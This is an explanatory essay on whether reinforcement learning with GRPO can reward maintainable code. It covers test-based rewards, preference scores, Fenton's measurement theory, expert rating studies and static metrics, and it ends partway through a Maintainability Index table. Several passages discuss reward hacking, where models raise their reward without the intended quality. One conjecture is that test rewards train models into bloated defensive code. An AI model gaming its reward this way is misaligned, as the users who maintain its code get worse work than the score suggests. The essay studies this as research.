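# Can code quality be learned through reinforcement learning? The problem of defining a reward for maintainable software

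## The claim and what reinforcement learning needs from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, some procedure gives that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. AI companies use this method on a large scale to teach language models to program. They take the reward mostly from tests, which are short programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

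A test reward of this kind depends only on whether the code works, so it carries very little information about code quality, meaning the properties code has beyond doing its job. The main one here is maintainability, which is how easily and safely people can understand the code and change it later. Security and speed are qualities too, but a fast, secure program can still be very hard to change.

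People who work with current models complain about this. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in April 2026 that code from AI agents works but is "really gross", full of copy-paste and "awkward brittle abstractions", according to the notes on his talk in *Andrej Karpathy — From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, on John D. Cook's blog, a programmer using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 reports that the agent commonly wrote two to three times as much code as the job needed. In one session, the programmer spent half an hour getting the agent to write a few hundred lines, then four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. These are the impressions of only two users, but they are similar.

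### The argument

The obvious remedy is to reward good code as well as working code. A common argument holds that this must fail:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a scalar reward, that is, one number for each output.
2. No good scalar metric of code quality exists.
3. So reinforcement learning cannot teach code quality.

Nobody seems to have made the whole argument, but parts of it appear in published work. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, treats software quality as a collection of signals rather than a single metric, which is close to premise 2. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, similarly argue that the things people want from a program conflict and are hard to combine into one reward. Code can compile and then fail its tests, or work correctly and be hard to understand. However, they do not conclude that training for quality must fail,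 and they survey more than fifty papers in which researchers built rewards for software tasks despite these difficulties.

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives a more careful version of the claim. It says that many goals, such as good documentation, are hard to express as an algorithm that returns a score. Current reinforcement learning relies on such algorithms, so METR expects AI systems to do better on work that a program can grade. This does not rule out teaching them the skills that lag.

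Karpathy once came closest to making the full argument. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he called the learned scoring models of the time "just a vibe check" and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for open-ended work such as summarizing an article or rewriting code. Two years later, he had shifted his position. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he said that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent" and suggested that a council of language models acting as judges could probably do something reasonable even for writing. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, adds that nothing fundamental stops AI companies from training for taste in code.

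The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. Premise 1 is about what a training algorithm takes as input, while premise 2 is about what software engineers have managed to measure. Connecting them requires two assumptions that usually go unstated. The first is that a reward must be an established metric, one that is already defined and has some standing among engineers before training starts. The second is that an imperfect metric is useless as a reward, which is needed because premise 2 is only that no *good* metric exists.

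The first assumption fails if a useful reward can come from something that no engineer would call a metric. Candidates include a classifier trained on well-kept projects, a language model that reviews or compares solutions, and a trial of whether someone can make a later change to the code. Testing the assumption therefore requires evidence of how well each candidate tracks maintainability. *CRScore++* (2025) applies this idea to a related task, writing code review comments. It combines a language model's judgements with the output of linters (programs that flag suspicious code) to form a training reward. According to the paper, automatic checks are reliable but need structured tasks, while a model's feedback covers unstructured text but is subjective.

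The second assumption can be tested by training on scores that everyone admits are crude, then checking the results with an independent measure. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) used a scalar quality score as the reward, and human annotators who did not know which model had written which code confirmed the gain. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its reward from programs that analyze code for security and maintainability problems. Cosine's *Training against slop* describes a reward that combines correctness with a quality grade, although a vendor's account of its own method is weak evidence that the method works. The main objection to the assumption is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for.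 *The Verification Horizon*, from researchers on Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that any fixed reward will eventually be hacked as the model grows more capable. If so, the second assumption is too strong as usually stated, but a weaker form still holds, that an imperfect reward is useful only up to a point.

### How reinforcement learning on code works

A training run on code repeats a short cycle with different tasks. The system gives the model a task, such as writing a function that generates Fibonacci numbers. The model writes several solutions, which differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random, and the system runs each solution against a set of tests for the task. In the usual scheme, as Robeyns and Aitchison describe it, a solution that passes every test counts as correct and earns a reward, and any other solution counts as incorrect. The training algorithm then adjusts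 the model's parameters slightly to make solutions like the correct ones more probable.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as the method is usually called, is practical because a machine can return a clear pass or fail, so no person has to score a million attempts. Beckett (2026) uses this point to explain why the method drove most of the jump in model capabilities in 2025. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called it the new major stage of training that year. In a later passage quoted by Willison (2026), he gave unit tests as the standard example of a reward that suits the method and writing as a contrasting case that is much harder to judge.

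Tests are imperfect too. They cover only some inputs, and project maintainers would reject many patches that pass them, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A test result is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for what developers want. Training on this proxy has still made models much better at programming, which is evidence against the view that an imperfect reward teaches nothing.

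The details depend on the training method. A widely used one is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, and its central formula is simple enough to work by hand. For each task the model writes a group of solutions. Solution number *i* receives a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts that reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / sd r

Here mean r is the average reward in the group and sd r is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. The algorithm makes a solution more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Masud and colleagues note that comparing solutions within a group reduces the need for a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward to expect.

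Suppose the model writes eight solutions and four pass. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing solution gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failing one gets −1. Suppose also that one of the passing solutions is clean and another is bloated, with the same calculation pasted in three places. Both get +1, so training reinforces the bloated solution as strongly as the clean one.

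On an easier task, all eight solutions may pass. Every reward and the mean are then 1, so every numerator is zero. (The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the task, even if the solutions vary widely in quality. The same happens when all eight fail. As a model gets better at passing tests, it passes all eight attempts on more of its tasks, and the solutions then differ only in quality, which a test reward doesn't measure.

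Adding even a small quality term to the reward makes a difference. Suppose a solution earns 1 for passing the tests and another 0.1 if it is also clean, by whatever standard. The table compares this reward with one based on the tests alone, for groups of eight solutions.

| Reward and group | Clean, passes | Bloated, passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only; four pass, four fail | +1 | +1 | −1 |
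| Tests only; all eight pass | 0 | 0 | none |
| Tests plus 0.1 for clean code; two clean and two bloated pass, four fail | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 |
| Tests plus 0.1 for clean code; four clean and four bloated, all pass | +1 | −1 | none |

When half the solutions fail, the bonus has little effect and the model still mainly learns to pass the tests. Once all of them pass, dividing by the standard deviation scales the same small bonus up to full strength. A term worth a tenth or even a hundredth of a point is then enough to steer the model on tasks it already solves, but the division also amplifies any mistakes in that term.

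### Metric, reward and preference

The formula also places few requirements on the reward. Adding ten to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. The rewards therefore need no unit or natural zero, and they need not be comparable across tasks, because the algorithm compares a solution only with others written for the same task. Only the order of the solutions' scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter.

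A metric has to do more than a reward. It is a number computed by a fixed rule and meant to describe the code itself, so that a team can compare the condition of two projects or check whether a file has passed some limit. People who object that no metric captures quality often have this use in mind, and they may well be right about it. But a score that cannot sensibly compare a payroll system with a video game could still rank eight solutions to the same exercise.

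A preference is a judgement that one piece of code is better than another, with no number attached. Suppose a reviewer compares four passing solutions in pairs, making six comparisons, and the solutions win three, two, one and zero of them. These win counts are a scalar reward, and nobody had to define quality or create a metric for it. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is about 1.12, so GRPO would assign advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Preferences can be inconsistent, though. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each solution has one win, so the comparisons provide no training signal.

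Developers often train a second model on many such comparisons so that it can score new outputs without further judging. Interconnects' *Beyond human data*, an article from a newsletter on AI training, describes using a language model to pick the better of two outputs and then training a preference model on those choices to map text to a score. Its broader point is that any function can serve as the score. Premise 1 is therefore true, but it requires very little, because reinforcement learning needs a number and numbers are easy to produce.

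The kind of error in a reward matters more than the amount. Suppose a scorer ranks the better of two solutions higher only 60% of the time. In a group of those two, the better solution gets +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in 40%, an average of +0.2. This favours the better solution only weakly, but over thousands of tasks the random mistakes largely cancel out, so training still moves the model in the right direction. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, because they move the model the same wrong way each time. If the scorer always favours code with fewer lines, for example, the model will learn to cut lines, including the ones that made the code readable, and more training will make the problem worse. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether an imperfect reward is usable or harmful.

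### Why test rewards favour defensive code

A discussion on the forum LessWrong suggests that a test reward does some harm to code quality, beyond failing to measure it. In a comment from about spring 2025 on *faul_sname's Shortform*, a running series of short posts begun in 2023, the pseudonymous user faul_sname (2023) argues that as language models got better at writing code that works, they got worse at writing clean, idiomatic code.

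The comment illustrates this with two versions of one Python function, written in the style of an older and a newer model. The function should find the distance from every point in a network to the nearest of several starting points. The version in the style of the original GPT-4 takes 14 lines and its intent is clear at a glance, but its last line refers to a variable that does not exist, so it crashes on every run. A programmer could fix it in seconds, but its reward would be zero if the reward were based on passing tests.

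The version in the style of Claude Sonnet 3.7 is about 50 lines long with comments and almost certainly works, but it contains a good deal of unnecessary code. It keeps a separate record of the points it has visited, though its list of distances already contains that information. It checks that each point it takes from the queue lies inside the network, though earlier checks let only valid points in. It also has a branch for finding a shorter route to a point it has already reached, which cannot happen because this kind of search reaches points in order of distance. Anyone who maintains the function later has to read that branch and work out that it never runs.

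The proposed explanation is that incentives changed. Older models learned from human-written code and then from human raters' preferences. Newer models have to produce code that runs and works the first time. This requirement heavily penalizes an elegant solution with a bug, while "adding redundant checks is lightly penalized if at all".

The arithmetic of GRPO is consistent with this, and the effect may be stronger than faul_sname described. In a group of eight solutions, four might be written in a plain style and four in a defensive one. Suppose two of the plain solutions pass and three of the defensive ones do, because one extra check happened to catch an odd input. With five passes out of eight, each passing solution gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one −1.29. The average advantage is +0.26 for the defensive solutions and −0.26 for the plain ones. The test reward therefore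 trains the model towards the defensive style as a whole, including its useless checks, even though the reward contains no term for style. In the basic form of GRPO, every piece of text in a solution shares that solution's advantage, so a line that does nothing is reinforced as strongly as the line that made the code pass. Another user in the thread, 1a3orn, makes a similar point about the odd words in some models' reasoning, comparing them to the superstition of an athlete who credits two great games to a breakfast sandwich.

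This remains a conjecture about real models. The two functions are faul_sname's imitations, not recorded outputs, and nobody in the thread cites training data from an AI company. A user called p reported a tendency in the opposite direction: OpenAI's o3 left comments out of code, sometimes deleting existing ones, and p wondered whether shorter code earned better rewards. Still, the mechanism requires only a reward for passing tests and a defensive style that passes slightly more often.

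In the replies, the user β-redex suggests having models write mathematical proofs that their programs are correct. A computer can check such proofs, which makes them hard to game, but β-redex concedes that specifying what a real system should do might become the new bottleneck. A proof would also show only that the code is correct, and the useless branch would still be just as hard to read. Nathan Helm-Burger considers this an ordinary engineering problem and suggests improving the graders if they approve of bad code, perhaps starting from a large collection of code that solves its problem in an ugly way. Garrett Baker worries that the ugly code will end up in the training data of later models, which would make the tendency to write it harder to remove.

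Some months later, around autumn 2025, Bronson Schoen guessed that models write this way because they never have to maintain their own code in training. Schoen expected their code to become very clean once they had to build on it over longer periods, and then to drift towards whatever patterns suit many AI agents working together, which people may or may not find readable.

In reply, faul_sname predicted an earlier solution, arguing that language models could already review code well enough to catch many of these faults and that developers could turn the reviews into a reward with existing methods of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Setting this up would be fiddly but would need no technical advance, and developers would do it once good code became a bigger competitive advantage than high benchmark scores. If that is right, the missing signal was available all along and the first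 hidden assumption is false, since a code review is not a metric in any established sense. The complaints about models from 2026 are consistent with the prediction and suggest that developers had not yet put enough weight on such a reward. Karpathy gave the same explanation when he said that aesthetics were not yet part of the training.

Schoen and faul_sname nevertheless describe two different rewards. One is based on a reviewer's opinion of the current code, and the other on what happens when somebody has to change it. A reviewer can like code that turns out to be hard to extend, or object to repetition that never causes trouble, and in those cases the two rewards would train the model in opposite directions.

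## What maintainability means and why people rank code differently

A reviewer's opinion and a trial change can lead to opposite conclusions because they measure different parts of maintainability. The usual reference for the term is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard on software quality. According to arc42, a project that publishes reference material for software architects, the standard defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently "the intended maintainers" can modify a product. Modifications include corrections, improvements and adaptations to new requirements, and the people making them may be specialists, business staff or end users.

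The notes to the definition allow maintainability to mean either a capability of the product itself or the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. If a team loses its only expert on a system, maintainability falls only in the second sense, because the code is the same but now takes longer to change.

The standard divides maintainability into five parts, which the reference page *Maintainability* defines roughly as follows:

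- Modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others.
- Reusability: more than one system can use the same piece.
- Analysability: maintainers can work out what a change would affect, why something failed and which parts need editing.
- Modifiability: maintainers can change the product without introducing defects or making it worse.
- Testability: maintainers can set criteria for tests and carry the tests out.

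These parts can conflict. Splitting a program into twenty small components may limit how far each change spreads, but it may force a maintainer to open a dozen files to trace one failure. The standard deliberately omits methods for measuring the parts and weights for combining them, as Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner note in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020). Two people can therefore accept the definition and still rank the same programs differently.

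### Correctness, readability and style

Maintainability is separate from correctness, which is whether the code does what it should. The crashing function in faul_sname's comment was incorrect but easy to fix, while the longer one worked but was tedious to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of AI-written code, keeps correctness, maintainability, speed and security separate instead of combining them into one score. Kadam treats correctness as a control, since a technique that makes code tidier but breaks it has not improved the code.

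Readability is narrower than maintainability. Schnappinger and colleagues use the word to mean how easily a person can parse the code's text, which depends on things like indentation and line length. They distinguish it from understandability, which is how easily a person can tell what the code is for and where to make a change. A formula with one-letter variable names is easy to read in this sense, but a newcomer may not know what the letters stand for.

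Style is narrower still, covering conventions such as where brackets go and how names are capitalized. A formatting program can fix much of it in seconds. Consistent style helps readers a little, but a well-formatted program with the same calculation pasted in three places still needs three edits when the calculation changes. Researchers often group these qualities together. For example, Kadam puts naming, structure, idiomatic style and documentation in a single category with maintainability, so an improvement in that category may mean better names and no change in structure.

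### Maintainability as an expected cost

A definition in terms of cost shows why maintainability is hard to measure:

expected cost = E[cost(change | code, maintainer)] = Σ P(change) × cost(change | code, maintainer)

For each change someone might later want, the formula multiplies the probability of that change by the effort this maintainer would need to make it in this code, then adds up the results. A lower total means more maintainable code. The measure of effort should account for damage as well as working time. If a ten-minute edit has a 5% chance of introducing a bug that takes four hours to find and fix, the expected effort is 10 + 0.05 × 240 = 22 minutes. The formula is difficult to apply because nobody has requested these changes yet, so the probabilities are forecasts.

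A program that exports reports in several file formats could be written in two ways. Version A is one function with a branch for each format. Version B puts each format in its own plug-in file, and the main program loads all the plug-ins in the same way. Adding a format might take 20 minutes in A, because the programmer has to edit a long function, and 10 minutes in B. Changing every format at once, for example to print the date on each report, might take 10 minutes in A and 40 in B, because the programmer has to edit every plug-in.

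Suppose these are the only two kinds of change, and let p be the probability that the next change adds a format. The expected costs in minutes are:

A: 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p

B: 10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p

The two are equal when 40p = 30, so p = 0.75. Version A is more maintainable below that value and version B above it. Which version is better depends on what the users will ask for, so a reviewer can't determine it by reading the two files more carefully.

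It also depends on who makes the change. Suppose an AI agent can edit all the plug-ins in one pass, so changing every format in B takes it 15 minutes, and its other changes take as long as a person's. B's expected time for the agent is then 15 − 5p minutes, and the crossover drops from 75% to 33%.

| Chance that the next change adds a format | A, either maintainer | B, person | B, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
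| 25% | 12.5 min | 32.5 min | 13.75 min |
| 50% | 15 min | 25 min | 12.5 min |
| 75% | 17.5 min | 17.5 min | 11.25 min |
| 90% | 19 min | 13 min | 10.5 min |

At 50%, a team of people should prefer A and a team of agents should prefer B. The agent is hypothetical, but Kearney (1986) already observed that the difficulty of a programming task depends on the programmer's experience and ability, the specific task, the subject area and the programming environment, as well as on the program.

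The better choice also depends on how long the code will be used. If B takes an hour longer to write and 90% of changes add a format, B saves six minutes per change and makes up the extra hour after ten changes. For a script that its owner will delete next month, A is the better choice. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore, a software consultant, illustrates the long-run effect with a simple model. Shore assumes that each month of new code brings ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in every later year. A team then spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. Halving the maintenance time delays that point to 68 months, and doubling it brings the point forward to 10. The inputs are illustrative, but the model shows how a difference in maintenance time that hardly matters in a project's first weeks can greatly reduce the time left for new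 work a few years later.

Shore counts bug fixes, cleanup and upgrades as maintenance but leaves out new features. By that definition, adding a format is not maintenance, so p is zero and version A is more maintainable. The ISO definition includes adaptation to new requirements, so B can be more maintainable. Two engineers who agree on every fact about the code and its future could therefore rank the two versions differently.

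Finally, the formula depends on the surrounding codebase. If the company's other programs already use the same plug-in system, maintainers know where to look and B takes less effort to maintain. A new function may also look excellent on its own but duplicate one that already exists in another folder.

### The case against a single number

Norman Fenton, a software engineering researcher, gave the objection to quality scores its most rigorous form. He used measurement theory, which studies when numbers faithfully represent the things they describe. In *Software Measurement* (1994), he concluded that the search for a general measure of software complexity is "doomed to failure". His reasoning also applies to any other quality by which people rank programs, including maintainability.

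The reasoning rests on a rule called the representation condition. Suppose people judge some programs to be at least as complex as others. A measure M represents their judgements if, for any two programs P and Q:

Q is at least as complex as P if and only if M(Q) ≥ M(P)

The "if and only if" means that the number must reflect every judgement people make and must not add any that they don't make. Fenton applied this rule in an earlier paper, *When a software measure is not a measure* (1992), to show that no single real-valued measure can capture an intuitive notion of program complexity.

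Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a numerical score ranks every program against every other. People's rankings have gaps, because sometimes neither program seems at least as complex as the other. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order. Giving an unranked pair any scores, even equal ones, adds a judgement that nobody made, which breaks the second requirement.

The export program shows how such gaps arise. Each version can be described by two numbers, the work needed to add a format and the work needed to change all of them. A is (20, 10), B is (10, 40), and a hypothetical version C is (25, 45). If a version is better only when it takes no more work for either kind of change, A and B both beat C, but neither beats the other. A simple average gives A 15, B 25 and C 35. This correctly puts C last, but it also puts A ahead of B, which the rule does not support.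 The pairs themselves represent the partial order without adding a ranking between A and B. Fenton's 1992 paper makes the same general point, that an ordering of this kind can be measured faithfully if the values need not be single numbers.

The argument is sound, but a training reward does not need to meet the second requirement. Tian (2019), in *Software Metrics and Quality Engineering*, a set of university course slides, requires only that a complexity measure agree with the ranking where one exists, and explicitly does not require the converse. The simple average meets this weaker standard. A reward must not score C above A, and it has to score one of A and B higher or give them equal scores.

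A particular team can have good reasons to prefer one version. If it expects 90% of changes to add a format, the average change should take 19 minutes in A and 13 in B. That gives each version a single number, specific to this team and its forecast. The forecast can be rough, since it only has to fall on the right side of 75%, where the two versions take equal time, and mistakes near that point waste little time. If the true figure is 70%, a team that wrongly chooses B loses two minutes per change. At 25% it loses 20 minutes per change, but a forecast that far off is less likely.

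Version C is worse whatever happens, so judging it requires no forecast. Much of the code that people complain about resembles C. Removing the branch that never runs from faul_sname's second function would make most later changes slightly easier and hardly any harder. A model could learn something from a reward that penalized only faults of this kind, without anyone having to settle an argument about design.

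In *Evaluating software complexity measures* (1988), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed nine properties that any sensible measure of complexity would need. She tested four known measures, including a simple count of statements, and none had all nine.

In *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties*, Beyer and Häring (2014) explain each of Weyuker's properties with small examples. Some properties exclude measures that are too coarse or too fine. Programs must not all get the same score, and only finitely many may share any one score, but some different programs must score the same, and some programs that do the same job must score differently. Other properties concern how code combines. Adding code must never lower the score, two equally complex pieces can become unequal when the same third piece is attached to each, reordering statements can change the score,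 and a whole can be more complex than the sum of its parts. The remaining property is that renaming variables must not change the score.

Cartwright (1998), in a doctoral thesis on software metrics, reports a proof by Horst Zuse that two of Weyuker's nine properties contradict each other, because one treats complexity as a matter of size and the other as a matter of comprehensibility. Weyuker disputed this. Beyer and Häring later showed that the published list is not contradictory, because a measure called DepDegree has all nine properties, given some technical conditions on one of them. DepDegree counts, for each statement, the earlier assignments that could have set the values it uses. Cherniavsky and Smith (1991), in *On Weyuker's axioms for software complexity measures*, also criticized the properties, by constructing a measure that has all nine but no practical use. Fenton considered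 their criticism invalid but found a different problem with the properties.

The renaming property matters most for maintainability. A measure that has it gives the same score to a well-named program and to a copy in which every name is a random string, though the copy would take far longer to change. Beyer and Häring accept that names affect understanding but consider them a form of documentation that an analysis of program structure cannot quantify. Weyuker's properties therefore describe structural complexity, and a good reward for maintainable code ought to violate at least the renaming property.

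### Valid measures and useful ones

Cartwright separates whether a measure is valid from whether it is useful, and a measure can be useful even if it fails the formal tests. A count of lines is a valid measure of a program's length, whether or not length predicts anything of interest. Function points, a way of estimating the size of a software project, fail the formal tests, yet the thesis reports that managers use them widely. Experiments and field data, rather than the axioms, have to show whether a measure is useful.

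Briand, El Emam and Morasca (1995), in *On the Application of Measurement Theory in Software Engineering*, similarly argue that averages and related statistics work well enough when the gaps between scores are only roughly right. Strict theorists hold that researchers should not use these statistics on scores that only rank things, because the gaps between such scores have no meaning. Briand and colleagues reply that this rule would seriously hold back research.

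This old dispute matters for GRPO because GRPO's advantages depend on the relative gaps between rewards as well as on their order. In the earlier example of four solutions with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the second-best solution had an advantage of +0.45. Cubing the scores gives 27, 8, 1 and 0, which keeps the same ranking but raises the average to 9. The second-best solution then gets −0.09, so training would make it slightly less likely instead of more likely. A score that only ranks code can still give useful training, because the best solution still gains and the worst still loses, but its arbitrary gaps determine whether the solutions in between become more or less likely. Expected maintenance time in minutes avoids this problem because its gaps are real amounts of time.

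### How far experts agree

If maintainability depends on so much outside the code, experts who see only the code should often disagree. Schnappinger and colleagues tested this with 70 professionals, including developers, quality analysts and researchers from companies such as BMW, Facebook and Oracle. The participants submitted 1,976 ratings of code from nine Java projects, five open-source and four commercial. The final dataset covers 519 classes (the units that make up a Java program), each with at least three valid ratings.

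The raters judged whether each class was easy to read, clear in meaning, complex, in need of splitting up and, overall, maintainable. They answered each of these five questions on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with no neutral option. Ratings for clarity of meaning correlated most strongly with ratings for overall maintainability, at 0.80, compared with 0.72 for ease of reading.

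The researchers then compared every pair of ratings that different people had given the same class, 2,872 pairs in all. The two raters differed on at least one of the five questions in 73.4% of pairs, but this is a strict test because even a one-point difference counts as disagreement. The differences added up to more than five points in 17.2% of pairs, an average of more than one point per question, and to more than ten points in about 1%.

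These figures suggest moderate agreement at best. The final labels put 78% of classes on the maintainable side of the scale. Two people who gave overall verdicts at random, in the same proportions as those labels, would differ by at most one point about 73% of the time, so agreement to within a point is not impressive by itself. The researchers also oversampled classes with unusual characteristics, so people may disagree more or less about ordinary code.

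Two raters gave nearly opposite answers to all five questions about one class. The class mixed simple and complicated methods, and its variable names explained little, but its documentation was good. The researchers concluded that both raters had reasonable grounds for their answers to every question. In another 24 cases, raters gave identical answers to the four specific questions but reached different overall verdicts. They may have weighted the same qualities differently or noticed something the four questions didn't cover.

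Colleagues at one company agreed more, with large disagreements in 9.9% of pairs. Shared experience of similar software could explain this, because it gives people similar expectations about what will change and who will change it. Schnappinger et al. do not draw that conclusion. They found no such effect in other groups and had too few ratings per class to separate subject knowledge from personal preference. The commercial code was also rated mainly by employees of the company concerned, so the colleagues may have rated a different mix of code from other participants.

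To get one label per class, the researchers used an algorithm that estimates the correct labels and the raters' reliability together. It gives each rating a provisional weight, finds the most probable label for every class, re-estimates each rater's error rate from those labels, and repeats. The method became popular through the example of several doctors diagnosing one patient, which fits only partly because a patient has one true condition, while a class can be easy for one team to maintain and hard for another. Combining opinions brings the label closer to the truth if disagreement is mostly noise, but if raters disagree because they make different assumptions about the future, the combined label describes an average team that may not exist. A reward built from such labels would have the same limitation.

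The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because the raters estimated future effort and nobody measured it. The raters also saw each class in isolation, and the researchers acknowledge that this hid duplication and dependencies between classes, which are major parts of quality. Finally, the raters didn't rank several solutions to the same problem, which is the comparison GRPO makes. Agreement on that task could be higher, since differences in the raters' strictness wouldn't matter, or lower, since the solutions may be very similar.

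In their written comments, raters repeatedly complained about values written directly into the code, old code left in comments, unfinished "todo" notes and missing explanations where the code was hard to follow. Like version C, most of these faults make later changes harder under almost any forecast.

### Taste and context

Programmers often use "taste" to mean the judgement that remains once such plain faults are gone. Beyond the Prior's *Why LLMs (still) lack taste*, a blog post by a developer who builds software with language models every day, defines taste as the ability to choose the best of several correct options. Given two fast programs that both pass their tests, a developer with taste picks the one that will "cause the least pain six months later". This definition is close to the expected-cost formula with a six-month horizon.

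The post's main example compares two web server configurations, one that spreads traffic over several copies of the program and one that runs everything on a single machine. Neither is better in general. For an internal tool with thirty users, the extra copies add parts that somebody has to understand and update for no benefit. For a shop expecting a million visitors, the single-machine setup will soon need replacing. Lists of rules for good code don't settle such cases, because the rules depend on context and often conflict.

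According to the post, people acquire taste by working on many projects and seeing which choices cause trouble in which circumstances. A finished program shows what its authors chose but rarely why. The post concludes that no model, however large, can learn the reasons from code alone.

This is a strong argument against scoring code without its context, but it does not rule out a reward. Task designers can state the expected traffic, the team's experience and the likely next features, and give the same information to the scorer. The web server question then has a better and a worse answer. This does not fully meet the post's objection, because the post counts having to supply context as a failure of taste, and a developer with taste would ask for the missing facts before writing anything. A task could leave some facts out and reward the model for asking about them. If the facts are missing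 and the model cannot ask, a scorer that always prefers one of the two configurations teaches the model a habit that will be wrong for many of its users.

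## Whether any single metric measures maintainability

A static metric is a number that a program computes from source code without running it. The main candidates are lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, cognitive complexity, counts of rule violations and the Maintainability Index. Because the code is its only input, a static metric misses whatever depends on context. At best it can detect plain faults, like the branch that never runs in faul_sname's second function.

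### Lines, branches and symbols

Lines of code is the simplest metric, and researchers usually leave out blank lines and comments. It ranks faul_sname's 14-line function ahead of the 50-line defensive one, which fits the complaint about useless checks. But the count depends on layout. In Python, joining pairs of short statements with semicolons can nearly halve the count without changing what the program does.

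Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. The calculation treats each uninterrupted block of code as a point and each possible jump between blocks as an arrow. With E arrows and N points, the complexity is E − N + 2. A function with a single "if" has three blocks and three arrows, so it scores 2. In practice, the result is the number of decisions plus one. The metric does not measure the code between decisions, and nested decisions score the same as sequential ones.

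Halstead volume ignores the paths and counts symbols instead. It divides code into operators, such as plus signs and keywords, and operands, such as variable names and numbers. If the code contains N symbols in total and n different ones, then:

V = N × log₂ n

Halstead volume is N × log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators and operands in the code and n is the number of different ones. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick one symbol out of n, so volume is roughly the information content of the code. The line "area = width * height + width * depth" has four operators, three of them different, and five operands, four of them different, so its volume is 9 × log₂ 7, or about 25. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) describes volume as the amount of symbolic information that someone has to interpret. Volume rises with duplication, as it should, and pasting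 the same calculation in three places roughly triples it. But adding three features that users need also roughly triples it. Renaming "width" to a random string makes the code harder to read without changing its volume.

### Nesting and rule violations

SonarSource, the company behind the analyzer SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to fix some of these problems. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, summarize its three rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one costs nothing. Each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, adds a point. A break inside another one adds a further point for every level of nesting. A few small cases show how far it departs from cyclomatic complexity:

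| Structure | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Three conditions, one after another | 4 | 3 |
| Three conditions, each inside the last | 4 | 6 |
| One "switch" statement choosing among 12 cases | 13 | 1 |

Most programmers would agree that a flat list of 12 cases is easier to follow than three nested conditions. A metric that scores the flat list as simpler still doesn't account for names, comments, or whether a branch needs to exist.

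Analyzers such as Pylint for Python and PMD for Java list the places where code breaks their rules, and the number of violations can serve as a score. Some rules target faults that maintainers complain about. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran analyzers on 787,562 functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C, and on versions of each function that three AI assistants had written from its description. All three assistants often declared parameters and never used them, and Qwen2.5-Coder did this 213,264 times in Python alone.

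A raw count of findings gives a harmful fault the same weight as a harmless one. Clang-Tidy, the analyzer for C, has a check that flags neighbouring function parameters of the same type, since a caller could swap them by mistake. Many standard C functions have such parameters. Based on the shares Improta and colleagues report, this check produced about a third or more of all findings in the human-written C code.

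Small edits can also move the count in the wrong direction. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) tested how removing the comments from 12 Java classes affected SonarQube's results. The overall rating stayed at A, but the number of "code smells", SonarQube's term for signs of poor design, rose. The only smell to disappear was a FIXME note, which a developer had left to mark something that needed repair. Deleting the note removed one smell from the count without fixing the problem. Even real reductions in smells may not improve other aspects of the code. *REFINE* (2026), a system in which language models rewrite code to remove smells, lowered the smell count with all three models tested, but method length, testability and other measures did not improve consistently.

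### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index, or MI, combines three of these metrics in one formula:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC

V is Halstead volume, CC is cyclomatic complexity, LOC is lines of code and ln is the natural logarithm. The inputs are averages per function or module. A higher score indicates more maintainable code. According to *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), the formula's designers looked for the smallest set of metrics that would predict maintainability and compared the results with engineers' assessments.

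If a 50-line function with a volume of 1,000 and a cyclomatic complexity of 10 is split into five 10-line functions, the nine decisions remain, but each function adds one to the count, so the total complexity rises to 14 while the average falls to 2.8. Each new function also uses fewer distinct symbols, so its volume is only about 150.

| Term | One 50-line function | Each of five 10-line functions |
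|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 171 | 171 |
| Volume | −35.9 | −26.1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Lines | −63.4 | −37.3 |
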